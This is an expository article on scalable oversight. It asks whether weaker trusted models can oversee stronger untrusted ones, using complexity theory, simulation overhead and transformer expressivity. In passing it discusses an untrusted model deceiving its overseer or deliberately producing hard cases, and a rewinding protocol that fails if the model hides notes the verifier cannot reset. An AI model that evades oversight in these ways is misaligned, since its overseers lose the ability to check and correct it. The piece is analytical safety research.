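# Simulation overhead and the oversight of stronger AI models by weaker ones

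## The question and the terms it needs

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. Many proposed solutions give part of the checking to another AI model, usually a weaker one that developers have more reason to trust. Developers can test a small or older model thoroughly, or argue that it lacks the ability to deceive them, so they treat it as a *trusted model*, one they assume is not working against its users. They cannot assume this of their most capable system, so they treat it as an *untrusted model*, even if nothing is wrong with it.

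The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports research on this arrangement. One open problem in AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* is whether a trusted verifier with limited computing power can learn to solve tasks by interacting with a more powerful, untrusted prover. The *overseer* is the model or person that does the checking, and some decision depends on the result. During training, the decision is what label or reward to give an output. After release, it is often simpler. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), for example, a person has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

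An overseer that cannot work out what a stronger model would do seems unable to vouch for that model. The worry is that the overseer would have to *simulate* the untrusted model, meaning reproduce its computation step by step or at least its output on every input, and that a weaker machine lacks the resources to do so. Theorems can establish how much computation simulation takes, but whether oversight needs simulation depends on the overseer's task.

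### A long contract

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the drafting of a law or legal contract as its motivating example. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so a developer who trains a model to draft them needs to know that every passage is right. Paying experts to read an entire draft for each training label costs too much. Suppose an untrusted model has drafted a supply contract of 300 clauses, and a much weaker overseer has to assess it.

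The overseer might try to reproduce the draft by writing the same 300 clauses, word for word, from the same instructions. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so strictly the overseer would have to produce either the same draft given the same random choices, or the same possible drafts with the same probabilities.

It might instead predict some property of the draft without writing it, such as whether the contract will run past fifty pages or cap the supplier's liability. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, with 489 items. A monitoring method sees only a user's prompt, such as a request for a dad joke, and picks from several options how the model's reply will begin, for example with a greeting or directly with the joke's setup line. The method can do well on this test without being able to write the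 joke. The researchers determined the right answers by sampling real replies.

Checking that the draft is correct is a separate job, at least where correctness has a definite standard. Each cross-reference should point to a clause that exists, the sums in the payment clause should match the schedule, and no two clauses should impose contradictory duties. A contract can pass all these checks and still be a bad deal, so the overseer must also judge whether the draft is good. That takes a lawyer's judgement and some knowledge of what the client wants.

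In practice, someone can be able to do one of these jobs but not another. A paralegal can check the cross-references in a contract they could not have drafted. Someone who has worked with the drafter for years may predict the liability cap but have no view on whether it is wise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a clearer example from Go. No human player can tell the program AlphaZero which move to make, but determining who won a finished game takes little computation.

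The distinction between checking and judging is less firm, and much of the theory depends on turning judgements into things the overseer can check. In the contract example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the correctness of a passage by human judgement. The overseer can then treat an expert's verdict on a passage as a fact, and the problem is to request as few verdicts as possible. This lets the overseer check whether the whole contract is good, provided that the verdicts on small pieces are sound and that some known procedure combines them into a verdict on the whole. Neither condition is guaranteed. AISI lists systematic human error as a major problem for debate, a protocol in which two strong models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge.

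### Why a perfect copy is not a verdict

Suppose the overseer runs an exact copy of the untrusted model on the client's instructions and gets an identical draft of the contract. If clause 212 of the original quietly releases the supplier from its obligations, so does clause 212 of the copy. Comparing the two would confirm only that the copying worked, and somebody would still have to read the clause and recognise the problem.

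The overseer could run a copy on instructions that would be dangerous to try for real, or change the client's name and see whether the terms get worse. But the overseer would also have to judge each draft the copy produced.

Simulating the procedure that the client wanted carried out would settle the matter. In the formal work, the claim in dispute has the form "procedure *M*, run on input *x*, gives answer *a*". An overseer that can run *M* can check the answer itself and doesn't need the untrusted model. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies an overseer that has a description of *M* but is too weak to run it. The paper leaves open the harder case in which the overseer lacks even the description, as happens when people train an AI on a task they cannot perform. Contract drafting probably falls between these two cases, since one can write down a procedure for the arithmetic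 but can hardly write one for dividing risk fairly.

Honesty also differs from correctness. AISI's working intuition is that honesty is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, because a model may give its real best guess and be wrong. Even if an overseer somehow established that the draft was the model's best effort, it would still not know whether a court would uphold the liability clause.

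### Four ways of being weaker

The *capability gap* between two models is the difference in what they can do, whatever its source, but the source matters. For example, an overseer may have less time, meaning fewer steps of computation. It might be able to compare any two clauses of the contract but have too few steps to compare all 44,850 pairs.

The overseer may have less memory than the model it oversees. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and outputs one bit for each law, indicating whether the company broke it. An overseer that cannot hold all those pages at once has to reread them, which takes more time. For a language model, memory means both the length of text it can take in and the hardware that holds its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

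An overseer may also have less knowledge, meaning fewer facts and skills stored in its weights. Rereading will not help an overseer that has never learned how courts interpret a promise of "best efforts". Extra time makes up for missing knowledge only where the overseer can look it up or work it out.

The overseer may instead lack access to the other model's internals. Behaviour alone leaves much undetermined. In an example from *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), two different internal models of the world produce identical observations but lead to different decisions when the environment changes. An observer can sometimes still rule out at least one decision, which the paper calls weak predictability. This may be enough if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

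An overseer can have more or less access to a model. Guan and colleagues study a verifier that controls the machine the prover runs on but need not understand how the prover works. The verifier can save the prover's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask another, and the prover retains nothing of the first question. AISI suggests modelling partial understanding mathematically as a case where interpretability tools (methods for reading a network's internal computation) reveal a small high-level circuit but not how its components work. Some access seems to help even with modest predictions. On the joke test, the best results came from activation oracles (unrelated to the oracles of complexity theory), which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

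Experiments rarely vary one of these shortages at a time. In some tasks, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, showed a source article to the debaters but hid it from the judge. In other tasks, both sides had the same information but differed in skill and reasoning. Hiding an article resembles a lack of knowledge, but showing the judge the article would remove that shortage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid no articles. Their debater, Claude Opus 4.5, outscores their judge models on standard benchmarks. Those models ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to GPT-5.2, and people who were not experts in the subject also served as judges. This design captures a broader gap, which includes persuasiveness, but makes it hard to tell which shortage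 caused a judge's error. An overseer with about as much time, memory and knowledge as the model it oversees has *resource parity*, so shortages of those kinds cannot explain its mistakes.

### Time, memory and growth

A *Turing machine* is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It consists of a finite list of rules and a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell per step. Its running time is the number of steps it takes before it halts, and its memory, or space, is the number of cells it uses. The head reaches at most one new cell per step, so a machine cannot use much more memory than time, but it can use far more time than memory by reusing cells. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version for language models, the machine corresponds to a set of natural-language instructions, and the *transcript* of its run corresponds to the string of tokens (words and pieces of words)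 that the model outputs. The *overhead* of a simulation is the extra time or memory it uses compared with the machine it simulates.

Theorists ask how these quantities grow with the length *n* of the input, and they ignore constant factors. A running time of O(*n*²) is at most some constant times *n*². With *n* = 300, *n*² is 90,000, while 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more steps than any hardware will ever perform. *Polynomial time*, meaning at most some fixed power of *n*, is a rough stand-in for "feasible". It is especially rough for oversight, where a constant factor of ten, which this notation omits, could determine whether a company runs an overseer at all.

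The contract can illustrate the main classes of problems. If its clauses are formal conditions on *n* yes-or-no facts, such as whether the goods arrived late, then someone who knows all the facts can quickly work out who owes what. This puts the problem in P, the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time.

The next question is whether any combination of facts would make the contract require and forbid the same delivery. There are 2ⁿ combinations, and no known polynomial-time method always finds one that does this if it exists. But anyone given such a combination can check it quickly. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof, called a *witness*, that a machine can check in polynomial time. The "no" answer has no such obvious witness, so it is easier to convince an overseer that the contract contains a contradiction than that it contains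 none.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If the client and the supplier take turns settling the facts, deciding whether the client can avoid a penalty whatever the supplier does is a typical PSPACE problem. NP contains P, and PSPACE contains NP because a machine can try every witness in turn, reusing the same memory.

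A *circuit* describes a computation as a fixed network of gates, in which each gate combines the results of earlier gates and nothing loops back. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path through them. The gates may be logical (AND, OR, NOT) or arithmetic. One pass of a neural network over an input of fixed length is in effect a large circuit.

### Hard in the worst case

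Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs in November of VP≠VNP, an analogue of P≠NP for circuits of additions and multiplications. The two companies had also recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held, roughly, that testing whether a logical formula can be true takes exponential time in the worst case. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, put the probability of P≠NP at 96%. Even widely used hardness assumptions can turn out to be false, so an oversight claim that depends on one should name it.

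Statements like P≠NP concern the worst case: they mean that every fast method fails on some inputs, which may never come up in practice. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a problem for which nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Fortnow adds that P≠NP could hold even if existing solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. P=NP could also hold with an algorithm too slow to use.

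So a solver might find the contradictions in ordinary contracts within seconds, however long the worst case could take in theory. That is less reassuring when an untrusted model wrote the contract, because claims about typical cases assume that nobody is deliberately producing hard ones, and the model might be.

### Oracles, provers and verifiers

The theory represents human judgement, which does not come as a list of rules, as an *oracle*, a function that a machine can query but not inspect. The machine writes a question on its tape and receives the answer in one step. An oracle can also stand for a database, a web search or a sensor reading. A theorem *relativizes* if it still holds when all parties have access to any oracle. Several well-known theorems about proofs do not relativize because they depend on analysing the code of the computation, which nobody has for human judgement such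 as a lawyer's.

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful *prover* exchanges messages with a weak *verifier*, which then accepts or rejects a claim. In oversight, the prover is the untrusted model and the verifier is the overseer. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. *Soundness* means that a dishonest prover can convince the verifier of a false claim only with small probability. Chen and colleagues also want the protocol to be *doubly efficient*, meaning that the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work and makes far fewer oracle queries than the task requires.

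Soundness is always relative to a set of provers. *Statistical* soundness covers all provers, including those with unlimited computing power. *Computational* soundness covers only provers that run in polynomial time, and usually rests on an unproved cryptographic assumption. The rewinding protocol of Guan and colleagues is sound against any prover that the verifier can rewind, but fails if the model can store notes somewhere that rewinding does not reset.

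The claim that a weak model can oversee a strong one is therefore incomplete until it specifies whether the overseer's job is to reproduce, predict, check or judge. Once the job is specified, the question is which resource the overseer must match (time, memory, knowledge or access), and whether it faces a model that makes unintentional mistakes, a deceptive model of limited power, or any adversary at all.

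## What it costs one machine to simulate another

An overseer needs time and memory to reproduce another machine's computation. Theorists have studied how much of each this takes since the 1960s, and know far more about it than about how much predicting or judging takes. Most of their results concern Turing machines in general, so they also hold for AI models, although they are often too coarse to settle a particular case.

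### The universal machine

A *universal machine* is a Turing machine that runs other Turing machines. Its input is the rules of some machine *M*, written out as text, followed by an input *x* for *M*. For each step of *M*, the universal machine looks up the rule that applies, updates its own copy of *M*'s tape and moves a marker that stands for *M*'s head. When *M* would halt, the universal machine gives *M*'s answer. An ordinary computer works in much the same way, with fixed hardware that takes the program as data.

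The memory overhead is small. *M* may use more symbols than the universal machine has, so the universal machine writes each of *M*'s symbols as a short string of its own symbols. If *M* uses 1,000 symbols, ten binary digits are enough for each. The universal machine then needs about ten cells for every cell of *M*, plus some room for a description of *M*. This factor depends on *M* but does not grow with the length of the input, so it counts as a constant.

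It is harder to keep the simulation fast if *M* has more tapes than the universal machine. A *multitape* machine has several tapes, each with its own head, and can move all the heads in one step. Suppose *M* has ten tapes and runs for *t* steps. A universal machine with one tape can interleave the contents of all ten, but the markers for the ten heads may end up far apart. Visiting them all could take about *t* moves for a single step of *M*, so the whole simulation could need about *t*² steps.

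Hennie and Stearns reduced this to O(*t* log *t*) in 1966, using two tapes. In their construction, the markers stay in one place and the tape contents move past them. The machine divides the tape on either side of the markers into zones that double in size, and keeps some empty space in each zone. Most steps disturb only the smallest zones. The machine rearranges a zone of 1,024 cells only about once in 1,024 steps, using the second tape as scratch space, and the number of moves this takes is proportional to the zone's size. Each size of zone therefore requires a constant number of moves per step on average, and there are about log *t* sizes. Logarithms in this section are to base 2, so log *t* is about 40 for a run of 10¹² steps.

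The overhead can be much larger between machines of different kinds. A *random-access machine*, which is closer to a real computer, can jump to any memory address in one step, while a tape head must move there one cell at a time. Pippenger and Fischer showed in 1979 that a multitape machine can simulate *t* steps of a typical random-access machine in O(*t*²) steps. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Separating RAM and Multitape Turing Machines with Short Random Oracles*, give evidence that this bound can't be improved much. They prove that when both kinds of machine can query an oracle with random answers, some function takes a random-access machine O(*n*) steps but takes any multitape machine nearly *n*². They argue heuristically that a standard hash function could replace the oracle. An overseer built differently from the model it simulates may therefore have an overhead larger than a logarithmic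 factor.

### The time hierarchy theorem

The proof of the *time hierarchy theorem* uses efficient simulation to show that some simulation is impossible within a given time limit. If a time limit *g*(*n*) grows faster than *f* log *f*, where *f*(*n*) is another time limit, and *g* is simple enough for a machine to use as a clock, then some yes-or-no problem can be solved in time O(*g*) but not in time O(*f*). For example, some problem can be solved in *n*³ steps but not in O(*n*²) steps.

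The proof is a diagonal argument. It constructs a machine *D* that disagrees with every fast machine on at least one input.

1. The input to *D* is the description of a machine *M* followed by any amount of padding. Call the whole input *w*, and its length *n*.
2. *D* works as a universal machine and runs *M* on *w* itself, with a clock that stops the run after *n*³ steps.
3. If *M* answers before the clock runs out, *D* gives the opposite answer. Otherwise *D* answers "no". In both cases *D* takes O(*n*³) steps.
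4. Now suppose that some machine *F* gives the same answers as *D* but takes only O(*n*²) steps. *D* can simulate *F* in at most *c* × *n*² log *n* steps, where *c* is a constant that depends on *F*. On an input with enough padding this is less than *n*³, so the simulation finishes and *D* gives the opposite of *F*'s answer. That contradicts the assumption that *F* and *D* always agree, so *F* cannot exist.

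The last step depends on the padding. The description of *F* has a fixed length, so without padding the clock might run out before the simulation of *F* finished if *c* were large. Padding lengthens the input without changing *F*, and *n*³ exceeds *c* × *n*² log *n* once *n* is large enough, whatever *c* is.

Suppose an overseer that runs in O(*n*²) steps could take the description of any machine that runs in O(*n*³) steps and reproduce its answer on every input. The overseer could then reproduce *D*'s answers, which no O(*n*²) machine can do. So a machine with much less time cannot reproduce every computation of a machine with more. The proof needs no unproved assumption such as P≠NP. It also relativizes, because *D* only runs other machines and reverses their answers, so giving the overseer and the untrusted model access to the same human experts would not remove the limit.

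However, the theorem is weaker than it may sound. *D* is an artificial machine, and a particular model may spend *n*³ steps on something that a better program could do in *n*². The theorem also concerns only the worst case, as P≠NP does. Because it describes how running time grows with input size, it doesn't directly apply to a contract of exactly 300 clauses, or to an overseer with half the time of the model it copies. It does refute any general claim that a much slower overseer can reproduce whatever a model does. Someone who wants to rely on reproduction has to explain why their case is easier than the worst case, or leave part of the work to the untrusted model and only check it.

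### From time to memory

The same argument gives a sharper result for memory, because a universal machine needs only a constant factor more memory than the machine it simulates. Stearns, Hartmanis and Lewis proved in 1965 that if one memory limit grows more slowly than another, some problem can be solved within the larger limit but not the smaller. An overseer therefore cannot reproduce every computation of a model that uses much more memory than it does.

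The amount of memory an overseer needs to reproduce a computation is less obvious when only the computation's length is known. For a run of *t* steps, O(*t*) cells are always enough, and in the 1970s Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant reduced this to O(*t*/log *t*). They divided the run into stretches and drew a graph showing which stretches depend on the results of others. Simulating the run then becomes a game with pebbles. A pebble on a stretch means that its result is in memory, and the player may place one only when every stretch it depends on also has a pebble. The player can remove a pebble to free memory, but may have to recompute that stretch later. They showed that, with careful play, only a small share of the results need to be in memory at once. *Simulating time with square-root space* (2025), a set of notes on a talk by the theorist Ryan Williams, reports that others later extended the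 saving to essentially every kind of machine that theorists study.

For about fifty years nobody improved on this by more than a constant factor. Then *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams 2025; Journal of the ACM, 2026) proved that O(√(*t* log *t*)) cells are enough to simulate any multitape machine. Williams writes that theorists had commonly believed such a bound was impossible, and some had built on that belief. In 1986 Michael Sipser showed that certain randomised algorithms could do without randomness if some problems solvable in time 2ⁿ needed more than 2^(0.99*n*) memory (Lance Fortnow, *You Need Much Less Memory than Time*, Communications of the ACM). Williams's theorem showed that this assumption is false for multitape machines, and theorists have since replaced it with weaker ones.

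### How the new simulation works

Williams begins much as Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant did, by choosing a block length *b* and dividing the run into time blocks of *b* steps and each tape into blocks of *b* cells. They had shown how to rebuild any multitape machine so that its heads cross from one tape block to another only at the end of a time block. The rebuilt machine has one extra tape and is slower by a constant factor.

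To simulate one time block, the simulator needs the machine's state and head positions at the end of the previous time block. For each tape, it also needs the contents of the tape block under the head, as they were when the head last left that block. So each time block depends directly on only a few earlier ones, and their number varies with the number of tapes but not with the length of the run.

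The simulator cannot determine in advance which earlier blocks it will need, because that depends on where the heads move. Williams first gives an easier version of the proof that converts the machine into one whose head movements depend only on the length of the input. Oded Goldreich, in *Simulating Time in Square-Root Space*, also finds the reduction easier to see for such machines, but the conversion multiplies the running time by a logarithmic factor. To avoid this slowdown, the simulator in the full proof guesses, for every head and every time block, whether the head will move one tape block left, move one right or stay. These guesses take only O(*t*/*b*) cells and determine which blocks depend on which. The simulator tries every possible set of guesses in turn. If a guess is wrong, the simulation of some time block contradicts it and returns a failure value. Every later block that depends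 on this one then fails too, so the final result is a failure and the simulator moves on to the next set.

For each set of guesses, the dependencies form a tree. The last time block is the root, its children are the blocks it depends on, and so on down to the leaves, which hold pieces of the input or blank tape. A block that several others depend on appears several times. The tree has about *t*/*b* levels, and its number of nodes is exponential in *t*/*b*. The simulator works out a node's children only when it needs them, so it never writes down the whole tree.

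Finding the value at the root is an instance of *tree evaluation*, in which each leaf of a tree holds a string of *b* bits and each other node has a function that turns its children's strings into a new string of *b* bits. The obvious method works through the tree branch by branch and keeps partial results at every level. There are *t*/*b* levels and each takes about *b* cells, so the method needs about *t* cells in total, and dividing the run into blocks does not yet save any space.

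James Cook and Ian Mertz found a much better algorithm in 2024. For a tree with *h* levels and a fixed number of children per node, it needs O(*b* + *h* log *b*) cells. All levels share one working area of about *b* cells, even though that area is full of data that other levels still need.

For example, suppose a cell holds a number *x* that another level will use later, and the current level must compute 3*v* for some value *v*. It can add *v* to the cell, compute 3(*x* + *v*), and subtract *v* again to restore *x*. Repeating this with −*x* in place of *x* gives 3(*v* − *x*). The average of the two results is 3*v*, whatever *x* was.

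The functions in the tree are more complicated than "multiply by three", but they can be written as polynomials. For a polynomial of degree less than *m*, the algorithm evaluates it *m* times, each time multiplying *x* by a different *m*-th root of unity (a number whose *m*-th power is 1). When it adds up the results, every term that contains *x* cancels, because the powers of the roots in those terms sum to zero. The algorithm works in a finite field to keep the numbers small. Each level then needs only O(log *b*) bits of its own, to record which child and which evaluation the algorithm has reached.

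With *h* = *t*/*b*, the total is about *b* + (*t*/*b*) log *b* cells. Longer blocks need a larger working area but create fewer levels, each of which has its own record. For a run of 10¹² steps, ignoring constant factors, the two terms are as follows.

| Block length *b* | Levels | Cells in the working area | Cells for the levels' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁹ | 10³ | 10¹⁰ |
| 6.3 × 10⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁶ |
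| 10⁹ | 10³ | 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁴ |

The space requirements are about equal when *b* is near √(*t* log *t*), the block length in the middle row, which gives the theorem's bound. For the same run, the bound of Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ cells, and Williams's is about 6.3 × 10⁶. If each cell holds one bit, the bound drops from about three gigabytes to less than one megabyte, although the constants the notation omits could change both figures a good deal.

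The remaining √(log *t*) factor may be removable. Williams shows that O(√*t*) cells would be enough if some algorithm could solve tree evaluation in logarithmic memory. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) reaches O(√*t*) cells of free memory with a simulation that also borrows a very large memory full of other data and returns it unchanged at the end.

### The price in running time

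Fortnow points out in a CACM post that the simulation does not keep the original running time. The number of possible configurations of a machine with *s* cells of memory is exponential in *s*. A machine that halts never repeats a configuration, because repeating one would make it loop forever. Its running time can therefore be exponential in *s*, but no longer.

Williams's simulation takes exponential time. According to Williams, evaluating the polynomial for a single time block takes 2^Θ(*b*) steps, an exponent proportional to *b*. If *b* is 6.3 million and we again ignore constants, the number of steps has about 1.9 million digits. The original run has 10¹² steps, which a modern processor could finish in under an hour.

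The theorem helps only an overseer that has little memory but almost unlimited time. AI overseers are rarely in that position, because a smaller model usually has less of both and a company that uses one is often trying to save time. The theorem therefore has almost no practical value for oversight, but it does bear on what is possible in principle. Before 2025, one could have argued that an overseer with far less memory than the length of a model's run could never reproduce that run. For multitape machines, that argument now fails whenever the overseer's memory is at least about the square root of the run's length, and nobody has proved that it holds for smaller memories.

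Williams asks whether a compromise exists, for example one that uses somewhat more memory and much less time. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to evaluate the polynomials.

### Which machines the theorem covers

The square-root bound is for multitape machines with one-dimensional tapes. Williams also proves a bound of O((*t* log *t*)^(1−1/(*d*+1))) for tapes with *d* dimensions, and the saving shrinks quickly as *d* grows. For a run of 10¹² steps, the bound is about 1.2 × 10⁹ cells with two-dimensional tapes and 1.6 × 10¹⁰ with three-dimensional ones, which is not far below the old bound for one-dimensional tapes.

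The theorem also covers circuits, and therefore a single pass of a neural network. A machine can evaluate a circuit of size *s* in about √*s* cells, times some power of log *s*. This counts only working memory, not the input, which includes the description of the circuit. For a neural network, that description includes all the weights, so an overseer using this method would still have to repeatedly read the weights of the model it simulates.

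It is harder to determine whether a similar bound holds for random-access machines in general. The proof still works, with a small loss, if a machine's memory addresses are predictable from the step number alone. But if the addresses depend on the data, a single time block may need results from so many earlier blocks that even the list of dependencies takes too much memory. In *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, Williams (2026) announced forthcoming results with Danil Sibgatullin that go beyond multitape machines, but no public version seems to have come out by early December 2026.

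Most language models are randomised machines, which are harder for Williams's method to simulate. The method recomputes the same blocks many times and needs the same coin flips each time, and storing the flips of a run of *t* steps can take *t* bits. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (Ben Daniel, 2026) uses O(*t*/√(log *t*)) cells, and no randomness, to simulate randomised multitape machines that rarely err. For 10¹² steps that is about 1.6 × 10¹¹ cells, only a factor of six below the trivial bound. The same bound holds for quantum machines. When memory is logarithmic in the length of the input, randomness adds nothing, according to a proof that Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists among the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October 2026.

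Williams's theorem does not fully relativize, so it does not automatically apply to procedures that consult human judgement. But Williams also proves a version for machines that query an oracle, provided each query is at most about √*t* log *t* symbols long. This version uses about √*t* log *t* cells, slightly more than the main theorem. For a run of 10¹² steps, queries can be up to about 40 million symbols long, far longer than any question one would put to a lawyer about a contract.

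### Simulating a machine that guesses

A *nondeterministic* machine can choose between two moves at each step, and it accepts its input if any sequence of choices leads it to accept. Such a machine can solve any problem in NP in polynomial time by guessing the witness. If an untrusted model supplies the right choices, an overseer can follow the accepting run directly. Otherwise the overseer has to search the possible sequences of choices, of which a run of *t* steps has up to 2ᵗ.

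Until October 2026, the *exponential time hypothesis* suggested that such searches could not become much faster. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. According to the hypothesis, for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables.

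OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in the last week of October, and Anthropic then released a paper with its own proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^O(*n* log log *n*/√(log *n*)), apart from a polynomial factor. The algorithm works for conditions of any fixed length, so it also refutes the strong exponential time hypothesis, which held that the best possible time for *k*-SAT (satisfiability with *k* variables in each condition) approaches 2ⁿ as *k* grows.

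The refutation does not give a faster algorithm for every problem in NP. Fortnow notes in the same post that the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2ⁿ steps. Translating that problem into 3-SAT creates so many variables that the faster 3-SAT algorithm no longer saves any time.

The standard translation of a nondeterministic machine into 3-SAT has a milder form of this problem. It turns a run of *t* steps into a formula with about *t* log *t* variables. Even the sharpest version of the new algorithm takes longer to solve that formula than it would take to try all 2ᵗ sequences of choices.

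Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) avoid the loss in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* by using the division into blocks that Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant introduced. They guess how the heads move between blocks and turn each time block into a separate condition on its starting contents, its choices and its final contents. Each set of guesses gives a list of conditions with only O(*t*) variables. A stronger form of the new algorithm can solve such lists directly, although the conditions are much more complex than those of 3-SAT.

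A deterministic machine can simulate *t* nondeterministic steps in 2^O(*t*/√(log *t*)) steps. This confirms Richard Lipton's conjecture that 2^(ε*t*) steps are enough for every ε > 0. Earlier work had only improved the constant in the exponent.

Ignoring constants, the new bound lowers the exponent for a 1,000-step run from 1,000 to about 317. An overseer searching for the right choices would still need about 10⁹⁵ steps. Strassle and Subercaseaux add that the result cannot relativize, because Lipton's conjecture is false relative to some oracles, including almost every random one. An overseer therefore cannot count on even this small saving when the procedure depends on human judgement.

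The refutation also affects the open question about memory of whether the square-root simulation can be made faster. Williams noted in 2025 that a fast enough way of evaluating one natural kind of polynomial would refute the strong exponential time hypothesis, and took this as a sign that a faster simulation would be hard to find. Since the hypothesis turned out to be false, this is no longer a reason to expect difficulty, but nobody seems to have found a faster simulation yet.

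### P, NP and PSPACE in December 2026

Williams's theorem also made some progress on whether P equals PSPACE. Suppose time *s*^1.9 were enough for a multitape machine to solve every problem it can solve in memory *s*. Then, by Williams's theorem, memory of about *s*^0.95, times a small logarithmic factor, would also be enough, which contradicts the hierarchy theorem for memory. The same reasoning works for any exponent below 2, so multitape machines need nearly quadratic time for some problems that are solvable in linear memory.

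One of these problems is close to what an overseer might ask about another program. The task is to decide, given the program, its input and a number *k*, whether the program halts using at most *k* cells. Williams shows that, for every ε > 0, a multitape machine needs at least *n*^(2−ε) steps to do this in the worst case.

Separating P from PSPACE requires a problem in PSPACE that takes longer than any fixed power of *n*. Simulating time *t* in memory *t*^ε for every ε > 0 would be enough. No one knows how to achieve this by applying the simulation again to the work inside each time block, which is the obvious plan, because Cook and Mertz's algorithm also has to evaluate a polynomial for each block, and no known method does that in small enough memory.

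Whether P equals PSPACE was apparently still an open question in early December 2026. A proof that they are equal would also have shown that P equals NP, because NP lies between them, and P versus NP was certainly open. A proof that they differ would not necessarily have settled P versus NP, but none seems to have appeared.

According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the November 2026 proof of VP≠VNP shows that circuits that only add and multiply need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. The proof did not settle P versus NP. Ordinary programs can also manipulate the digits of their numbers, and it is still unknown whether one can compute the permanent in polynomial time.

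Experts disagree about how soon a proof of P≠NP might come. The day after the VP≠VNP result, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. Eight days later, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that researchers have no good approach to the problem and that he does not expect to live to see a proof by people or machines. Aaronson's view has some support, since AI systems have recently proved several lower bounds that specialists had thought out of reach. But a proof of P≠NP has to cover every possible efficient algorithm, including those that do far more than add and multiply.

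The time hierarchy theorem holds whether or not P equals NP. Even if P equalled NP and a fast algorithm could find any witness, some computations that take *n*³ steps would still be impossible for every overseer limited to *n*² steps.

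## What it costs one language model to simulate another

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* gives each position a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. The last layer yields the next token. The model adds this token to the input and runs through all the layers again to produce the one after it.

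Theorems about Turing machines measure computation in steps and cells. Work since about 2021 has related these units fairly precisely to the layers, tokens and weights that developers count.

### One pass is a shallow circuit

All positions in a layer are processed at the same time, so the longest chain of dependent operations in a pass runs from the first layer to the last and is no longer for a 300-clause contract than for a ten-word prompt. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe how theorists use this fact to derive an upper bound on what a single pass can compute. They replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit and join these circuits layer by layer. The number of gates in the resulting circuit grows polynomially with the input length *n*, but its depth stays constant. Averaging over many positions requires majority gates, which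 output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. If the model's numbers have about log *n* bits, a single pass can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, the class for constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates.

This probably rules out some simple tasks. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives the example of deciding whether one node in a directed graph leads to another. In a contract, this could mean checking whether clause 12 depends on clause 212 through a chain of cross-references. The limit assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which nobody had proved as of August 2026. If it is, a large model that answers at once cannot always reproduce a small model that reasons first, at least on long enough inputs.

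### Reasoning tokens as time

A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes input that the next pass can build on, so each token adds one more pass to the sequence of dependent operations.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that *t* reasoning tokens are enough to simulate *t* steps of a multitape Turing machine. In their construction, each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and how its heads moved. The transformer never writes out the tape, so to find the symbol under a head, it adds up the earlier moves to get the head's position, looks for the last step at which the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

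Conversely, they prove that a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes *t* reasoning tokens on an input of length *n* in about *t*² + *n*² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of steps grows quadratically because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Combined with the time hierarchy theorem, this means that transformers can do some tasks with *t*³ reasoning tokens that no transformer limited to O(*t*) tokens can do, provided *t* is at least *n*. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

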